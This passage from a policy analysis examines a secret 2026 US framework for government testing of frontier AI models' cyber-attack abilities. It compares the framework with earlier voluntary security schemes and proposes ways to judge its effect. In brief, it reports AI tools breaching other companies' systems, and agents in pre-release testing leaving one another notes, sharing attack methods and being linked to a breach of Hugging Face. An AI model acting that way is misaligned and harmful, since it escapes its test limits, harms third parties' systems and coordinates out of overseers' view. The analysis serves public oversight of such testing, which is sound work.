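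These arguments apply less well to the framework's procedures. An attacker would learn little from knowing how many days a review lasts or whether a developer must respond to its findings. The government could publish the rules and withhold the tasks and names, much as AISI publishes details of how it runs its tests. But the government told Protect Democracy that it could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release.

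The claim of national security also seems to conflict with the official's remark in August. The exemption the government now cites covers classified information, but the remark implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified the framework later, or classified only part of it, or the official may have spoken imprecisely.

Critics of the classified benchmark, including Tech Policy Press, also have a practical objection. If a developer releases a powerful model without mentioning a government review, the NSA may have decided that the model fell below the threshold, or the developer may never have asked. The developer may also have refused a review, or completed one without disclosing it. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, so they cannot calculate what share of covered models the government has reviewed.

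In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) made a broader version of this objection, arguing that the public should not have to rely on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. Secret testing may still make a model safer, but outsiders could not confirm that it had.

### October's guidance and the senators' letter

The testing itself had become a security concern by the time the framework was ready. Days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, the White House announced that it had finished the framework (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

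In October, CISA and the NSA issued voluntary guidance on secure test environments, which are isolated computer systems where a model can attempt attacks without reaching anyone else's network. The guidance could help even a developer that never submits a model for review, because developers run many hacking tests of their own. But it adds no penalty for a developer that connects its test systems to the internet.

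Senate Democrats complained in August that the administration's approach to AI was "unpredictable" (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). A letter from senators called for compulsory standards. Congress would probably have to pass a law to create them, because the order disclaims any licensing requirement and Ball and Frazier found no existing law that clearly lets the president demand access to a model.

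### Whether any developer has changed a release

The best evidence that developers have acted on the order is 28 withheld messages that officials sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September. The messages named the partners that officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. At least some companies had therefore given the government lists of customers and received an answer. This is stronger evidence of participation than attendance at a briefing, because it required the companies to act.

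The messages are weaker evidence that the August framework changed anything. Officials sent the earliest one five weeks before the date on the framework, so the process was already running. Semafor had reported that the framework would probably mirror reviews already under way. Anthropic had given selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview before Trump signed the order. The government may have joined an existing practice, and developers may have proposed much the same partners they would have chosen on their own.

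In the spring, before the order, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to another 70, citing national security and a possible shortage of computing power. This was direct pressure over a particular model and did not depend on the framework.

Anthropic later released a public version of Mythos with additional safeguards, according to Gizmodo. This changed both access and safeguards, but the company had restricted the model on its own initiative in April and released the public version in June, before the framework existed. To attribute these changes to the order, an outsider would need to know what release Anthropic was planning before 2 June.

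Early access is valuable to the partners too. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called a place in the programme one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America". If partners use early access to fix their own flaws, the framework could improve security without changing a model or delaying its launch. But the government has not published what any partner found or fixed.

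The descriptions of the 28 messages do not show whether a developer postponed a launch or strengthened a safeguard. The index also mentions only the partners that officials approved, so readers cannot compare them with the partners that companies proposed. That comparison would be the most useful, because if officials rejected any proposed partners, the framework changed who received a model early.

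## What the cases have in common and what carries over to AI testing

The American testing framework is too new and too secret to judge by its results. Older schemes provide a comparison, because researchers know more about what firms did after joining them. The table compares eleven cases, including two earlier attempts to influence AI developers.

| Case | Demand | Who checked | What followed failure | Adoption | Practice change | Outcome |
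|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | Loose | Members, then outside auditors from 2005 | No expulsions in the early years | All members of the trade association | Little evidence | No detectable benefit |
| NIST framework | Loose | Nobody | Nothing | Common among large firms, but no national rate | Some gains alongside free expert help | No usable evidence |
| Cyber Essentials | Specific | Assessors, who test systems only for Plus | No certificate, and sometimes no contract | About half of large employers, few small ones | Some, according to interviews | Fewer insurance claims, with no correction for selection |
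| Defence contractors' self-assessment | Specific | Almost nobody until 2019 | Rarely, a lawsuit | Compulsory by contract | Gaps at every firm whose controls auditors examined | No evidence |
| Pipeline guidelines before 2021 | Loose | TSA, when it had the staff | Nothing | All ten operators interviewed | TSA did not track it | No evidence |
| Device makers' disclosure policies | Specific | Outside researchers | Nothing until the 2024 law | Four in ten manufacturers by 2025 | Steady growth, probably faster under the law | No evidence |
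| Secure by Design pledge | Partly specific | Nobody | Nothing | Hundreds of signers | A few plausible examples | No evidence |
| MANRS (internet routing) | Specific | The host privately, researchers publicly | A private report | Hundreds of networks | Better registration, little difference in blocking | No evidence |
| CISA's repair deadlines | Specific | Outside scans | Nothing, except for federal agencies | No sign-up | Probably faster repairs, especially at agencies | No evidence |
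| AI safety commitments | Mostly vague | Outsiders who read company documents | Criticism | 12 of 20 Seoul signers published a framework | New documents, little evidence about practice | No evidence |
| AI tests by agreement | A clear test, but no set response | Government testers | No set consequence | Five developers in the United States | No release known to have changed because of a test | No evidence |

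Of these cases, only Responsible Care has outcome data with a fair comparison group. The others can help explain why firms changed their practices, but they can't show whether fewer attacks succeeded.

### Five conditions tested against the cases

Five features might explain why some schemes changed practice more than others: a specific demand, outside verification, a gatekeeper, a credible threat of law, and results the public can measure.

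Firms' practices changed most visibly under schemes with specific demands. Device makers either published a way to report flaws or did not, and MANRS members had a numerical target for registering their addresses. The NIST framework and the early pipeline guidelines let firms choose their own goals, and officials could seldom say what had changed. Defence contractors are the clear exception. They had 110 written requirements, yet most of the firms audited were still not enforcing two-step login. Specific demands make it possible to check what firms do, but firms may still not comply.

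The defence scheme lacked outside verification. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes a similar experience among American health regulators. The regulators at first relied mainly on healthcare organisations to assess themselves under the health-privacy law HIPAA. When they began auditing a sample, they found that many lacked basic safeguards.

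Responsible Care does not fit this pattern, because outside audits brought no detectable fall in emissions or accidents. This is probably because the auditors checked whether a plant had a programme, which is much less informative than testing whether a control works, for example by trying to log in with only a password.

Gatekeepers have the best record on adoption. About half of Cyber Essentials holders first joined mainly because of a contract or a customer. Business customers may also explain why nearly all makers of connected devices for businesses had disclosure policies without a law requiring them. But the Department of Defense was also a gatekeeper, and for years it accepted its suppliers' word. If customers never check whether suppliers do what their certificates say, suppliers have a reason to get certified but little reason to do more.

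The evidence on whether the threat of regulation changes what firms do is mixed. Some device makers may have prepared early because the British government had started consulting on compulsory rules. Pipeline operators wanted to avoid regulation, yet one of them, Colonial, postponed its network review. AI companies loosened their safety policies while lawmakers were writing rules for the industry.

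The electricity industry provides a longer test of voluntary standards. A 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, and the industry then set up a body to promote reliability. According to Mitch and colleagues, some companies did not fully follow its voluntary standards, and the body asked for legal powers. Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. After decades without a law, companies had little reason to fear one.

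Public measurement has helped researchers more than it has changed what firms do. Some MANRS members corrected faulty announcements after researchers contacted them, but others kept missing a target that anyone could check. Investors barely reacted when American companies had to describe their security. Publicity seems to work only when somebody who matters to the firm pays attention.

Eleven cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2^5 = 32 ways, so at least 21 combinations have no case. Several conditions also tend to occur together, since an outsider can more easily check whether a firm has met a specific demand. The cases best support a combination of a specific demand, a check on what the firm actually does, and a loss for firms that fail the check. A customer or a government can impose that loss.

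### RAND's four elements

Mitch and colleagues arrived at a similar list by comparing seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and payment cards. They concluded that a regime needs four elements and that firms comply less when one of them is weak.

| RAND's element | Nearest of the five conditions | What happened where it was weak |
|---|---|---|
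| Security requirements | Specific demands | Officials left cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites unchanged for more than ten years |
| Compliance verification | Outside verification | Some scanners missed known flaws, so firms with serious weaknesses received payment-card certificates |
| Enforcement mechanisms | A gatekeeper, a threat of law or public exposure | The electricity body could not penalise companies before 2005 |
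| Leadership and institutional capacity | None | The health regulator lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose |

The five conditions omit the last element, but the earlier cases suggest that it belongs among them. TSA's pipeline branch once had a single employee, and the defence department risked running short of assessors. Delays can also lead people to bypass a scheme. When the federal programme for approving cloud services fell behind, some agencies used services it had not approved.

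Regulators in the regimes RAND studied also used penalties sparingly. A firm that failed usually had to write a plan for fixing the problem and meet the plan's deadlines, much as the suspended defence programme gave firms 180 days to finish their remaining requirements. Regulators kept the heaviest penalties for serious or repeated violations.

The study's evidence concerns compliance more than security. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which approach produces the best security, because firms publish too little data. Most of the regimes were also compulsory or tied to government contracts, so they are weaker evidence about firms that can decline. The two lists agree partly because both include the 2019 audit of defence contractors.

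### How AI testing differs

Checking what firms do should be easier in AI than it was in most of the earlier cases. The Department of Defense has about 200,000 suppliers, while only a handful of companies build frontier models, and journalists, researchers and rivals watch their releases closely. Mitch and colleagues expect the small number of developers to allow more direct and tailored oversight. Government testers can also run the model themselves, so they don't have to rely on the developer's description of it.

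A hacking test measures what a product can do, while most earlier checks measured what a firm did. A model that breaks into a simulated network has not failed a requirement in the way that a contractor without two-step login has. The same skill can help a defender find flaws, and the developer may have strong safeguards. To change practice, a scheme must also specify what the developer should do after each result. It might require stronger safeguards, a smaller first release or advance warning to the makers of vulnerable software.

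As with a chemical plant or a pipeline, the harm from a dangerous model falls largely on people outside the company, and AI developers have an unusually strong reason to hurry. Suppose two extra weeks of work on safeguards would cost a developer $40 million, mainly because customers would go to a rival that launched first. If the rival had to wait as well, the cost might be only $5 million. A common rule can therefore make the same safeguard much cheaper for each company than it would be for a company that delayed voluntarily.

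Models also change too quickly for a yearly certificate. A developer could release several models before a Cyber Essentials certificate expired, and AISI got different results from two versions of a model that were both called Mythos Preview. IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* recommended approaches organised around the stages of a model's life and around particular threats. These approaches would suit AI better than a single check each year.

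An AI model can also be dangerous before its release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that OpenAI researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, back to early May. AI agents involved in testing an unreleased model had begun leaving one another notes, and later shared partial methods of attack. A government test shortly before launch would come too late to prevent such an incident.

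### How the 2026 framework scores

Because the American framework is secret, any score depends on the executive order, reported details and what officials have done.

| Condition | Score | What is known | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific demands | Unknown | The order asks for up to 30 days of access | The threshold, and what a developer must do after a bad result |
| Outside verification | Partly met | The government runs the test | Whether anyone checks what the developer does next |
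| Gatekeeper | Partly met | Officials clear early partners, and the government buys AI | Whether contracts depend on taking part |
| Credible threat of law | Partly met | Officials have restricted releases, but the order rules out licensing | What happens to a developer that refuses |
| Results the public can measure | Not met | The government has published no results | Which models it has tested and what changed |

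The threat comes more from official pressure than from law. A permit system without a basis in statute "would be immediately frustrated by the courts", according to the legal website Just Security. But the government influenced at least one major release in June without such a system. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. The earliest of the withheld messages clearing partners dates from 25 June.

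The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described a more drastic step, in which the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's newest model, Fable, because of security fears. It is unclear whether a government test prompted either restriction. Both came before officials completed the August framework, so they are evidence of the government's influence over developers but not of the framework's effect.

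These events make the charge of hidden licensing more plausible than the order's text does. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework "'voluntary' in name only". Developers may comply because they fear losing contracts or official goodwill, even if they could win in court. But this pressure is a poor substitute for a clear rule, because developers learn that officials may object but not which safeguards would satisfy them.

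Secrecy also makes it harder for buyers to act as gatekeepers. Nolan reported that some developers of open models feared customers would prefer "government-approved" closed ones. A bank could decide to buy only models that the government has reviewed, much as some buyers require Cyber Essentials. But the government does not publish a list of reviewed models, so the bank would have to rely on the developer to say whether its model had been reviewed.

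The framework's secrecy also raises a question about outside verification. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the framework evidently does not prevent all such sharing. British testers can still give a second opinion on some American models, and they publish more of their results.

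Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that outsiders also cannot judge whether officials apply the rules consistently. Officials could meet the fifth condition by reporting how many models they tested and how often a developer then made a change, without publishing any test tasks.

### Independent assessors and published criteria

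Under the order, the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

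These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. Unlike some outside testers, they do not depend on AI developers for money. The Federation of American Scientists considers the time and cost the proposal would add manageable. A centre that took ten days to assess a model would use a third of the longest access period the order allows. Because the centres depend on government funding, they may be less willing to challenge the agencies than to challenge the developers. They could make a secret test more accurate, but the public would still not see the results.

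The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner and to base them on what an organisation does. A water company could then check whether it qualified for early access to a model that could help it find flaws in its systems. Officials could keep the list of partners secret, which would address much of their security concern. But they might still have to choose who got access if many organisations met the criteria.

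Others want civilian officials to take charge. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, told Nolan's readers that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency might publish more, but it would still need the NSA's expertise and have to keep some test details secret. CAISI is already part of a civilian department, and it appears to have published fewer than half of its evaluations.

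### RAND's four governance models

Mitch and colleagues designed their four options to make AI companies secure, especially against theft of model weights. Governments would need to adapt them to test AI models' hacking ability, but the options offer a useful range of ways to put pressure on companies.

| Option | How it would work | Likely security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
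| Law | A regulator inspects high-risk developers and can fine them or suspend their work | High | High | High |
| Condition of federal use | A developer needs approval before agencies can use its models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certificate | A consortium sets rules that bind companies once they join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Companies and government share information, expertise and standards | Low | Low | Low |

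The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. They fit the earlier cases fairly well, since voluntary schemes tended to attract firms without changing all of them. But the researchers rated a law highly on the assumption that the regulator would have enough staff and use its powers. TSA's 2021 directives did not ensure that every pipeline operator complied on time.

Under the proposed law, penalties would start at about $100,000 for moderate violations, such as gaps in documentation. For the worst failures, they would start at $10 million and increase each day the problem continued. The law would cap total fines, for example at 2% of a company's yearly revenue. The strictest rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This threshold is easy to state, but the amount of computing is only a rough guide to hacking ability. The executive order's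 threshold is based on a hacking test, so it suits the purpose better if the test is sound.

Federal purchasing would be quicker because it needs no new law. The government could refuse to buy a model until an approved assessor had tested it. However, a developer with few federal customers could ignore the rule, and strict requirements might lead others to stop selling to the government. Approvals would last for a set period, such as two years, but a major update would trigger another assessment. If developers released several major updates a year, the programme could face the same delays as the existing one for cloud services.

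An industry certificate would draw on the developers' expertise and could adapt quickly. It would also let competing companies decide how strict the rules should be. Mitch and colleagues expect weak incentives to join, and a consortium may hesitate to expose a member that fails. Responsible Care had the same weakness in its early years.

### Lessons from older security standards

Governments have tried to combine security standards with testing since the 1960s, when computers began serving several users at once. In *Cybersecurity Standards and Testing*, Baker calls the approach "at best a partial success", but also the closest thing to an answer anyone has found. Baker attributes its failures partly to politics and policy, which suggests better test methods alone would not be enough. Microsoft, which develops AI models and has an interest in the rules for testing them, published the paper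 in a series on lessons from other industries.

The American government's 1985 "Orange Book" illustrates the difficulty. It classified computer systems by level of security, mainly to help the government decide what to buy, though the government also hoped that the wider industry would benefit. Schneier (2001), in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, wrote that this never happened, mainly because testing was expensive, only a few laboratories controlled it, and the ratings did not suit civilian customers.

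All three problems could recur with AI. The NSA's test is for national security, but a hospital choosing an AI product needs to know how well the product's safeguards work and what access it can safely have. If a few cleared centres do all the testing, developers may have to wait. Small companies would also find it harder than large ones to pay for preparing a model and staff for review.

### Legal protection for developers that follow a standard

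Governments could reward developers for taking part in voluntary testing by limiting their legal liability. Under a law like Ohio's, which protects businesses with a recognised security programme, a developer might have a defence against some lawsuits if it submitted a model and acted on the findings. This could also encourage developers to keep better records of what they fixed.

Choi's objection to relying on NIST's framework applies to this protection too, since a flexible standard can protect a company whose precautions were weak. If developers received protection just for submitting a model for testing, they could ignore the findings and still have a defence when the model caused harm. If the standard were secret, victims might also be unable to find out what the developer had to do. A better law would protect only developers that had responded adequately to serious findings, and would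 let a court see the evidence.

### Tests that can block a release

A government could also block a release until the developer had fixed a serious problem. The executive order does not provide that power, but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that the order's benchmark is part of what a workable compulsory system would need. Congress would probably have to pass a law first, and developers might challenge it as a restriction on speech.

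This option would address the competitive problem most directly, because every developer would face the same rule. Its main cost would be mistakes. Suppose seven developers each release five models a year, making 35 releases, and four of those models need stronger safeguards. If the test correctly flags 90% of the four and wrongly flags 10% of the other 31, the expected numbers are:

models correctly flagged = 4 × 0.90 = 3.6

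models wrongly flagged = 31 × 0.10 = 3.1

Nearly half of the blocked releases would therefore be mistakes, even though the test is right 90% of the time. A quick appeal or second test could reduce the harm from each mistake. The government would also have to weigh the four dangerous models against the delay to defenders, who could use a new model to find and fix flaws.

Blocking a model also has limited value if a similar one is available elsewhere. CAISI estimated that one leading Chinese model was about eight months behind its American rivals. A delay could still give software makers time to fix flaws the test revealed, but it would not stop attackers from eventually gaining the same ability.

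### How to judge a voluntary regime

A public record could cover the same 35 releases. For each one, someone independent of both the developer and the testers would record whether the government tested the model before release, how many days of access the testers had, and whether a change followed each serious finding. The table gives invented results for one year and assumes, for simplicity, at most one serious finding per model.

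| Measure | Result | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tested before release | 28 of 35 (80%) | The seven untested models may be the most dangerous |
| Days of access | Median of 6 | Developers may give less time when a rival is about to launch |
| Serious findings | 12 of the 28 tested models | Testers may hesitate to record bad news |
| Findings followed by a change | 9 of 12 (75%) | The developer may have planned the change already |

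A government could truthfully announce that it had tested 80% of 35 new models, even if a change followed for only nine of the 35 (26%). The 26% may itself overstate the effect of testing, because outsiders could not tell which changes the developer had already planned, as with GPT-6.2 Astra.

To identify changes that were already planned, each developer could file a sealed plan before testing began, listing its launch date, safeguards and early partners. The record-keeper would then compare the plan with the actual release. If the developers had already planned five of the nine changes, the tests could have caused at most four, or 11% of all releases. A developer might file a deliberately weak plan to make its later changes look like responses to the tests, so the record-keeper should also compare the plan with the company's previous releases.

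The record would need to define "release" and "change" precisely. "Release" should include major updates and access for selected partners, because a model can cause harm before the public gets it. The record should also include the date a company begins using a model internally. "Change" could mean a delay, a stronger safeguard, narrower access or a warning to a software maker, but it should not include a promise to study the problem.

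One year of results would provide little statistical certainty. If nine of 12 findings were followed by changes, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from 43% to 95%. A second year with the same results would narrow it to between 53% and 90%. These ranges assume that each release is independent, but five releases from one company probably have much in common.

Comparing tested models with untested ones would repeat the mistake behind many claims about Cyber Essentials, because careful developers may be more willing to take part. Testers could get better evidence by randomly choosing which less capable models get a longer test, then checking whether the extra time leads to more findings and more changes. Limiting the experiment to less capable models would avoid setting the length of the most dangerous models' tests at random.

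Publishing the totals would reveal little to an attacker, and the government could wait several months before naming individual models. The record should also include how many software flaws the tests found and how many the makers fixed before release. Those figures would not measure how many attacks the scheme prevented, but they would come closer than a list of companies that agreed to take part.
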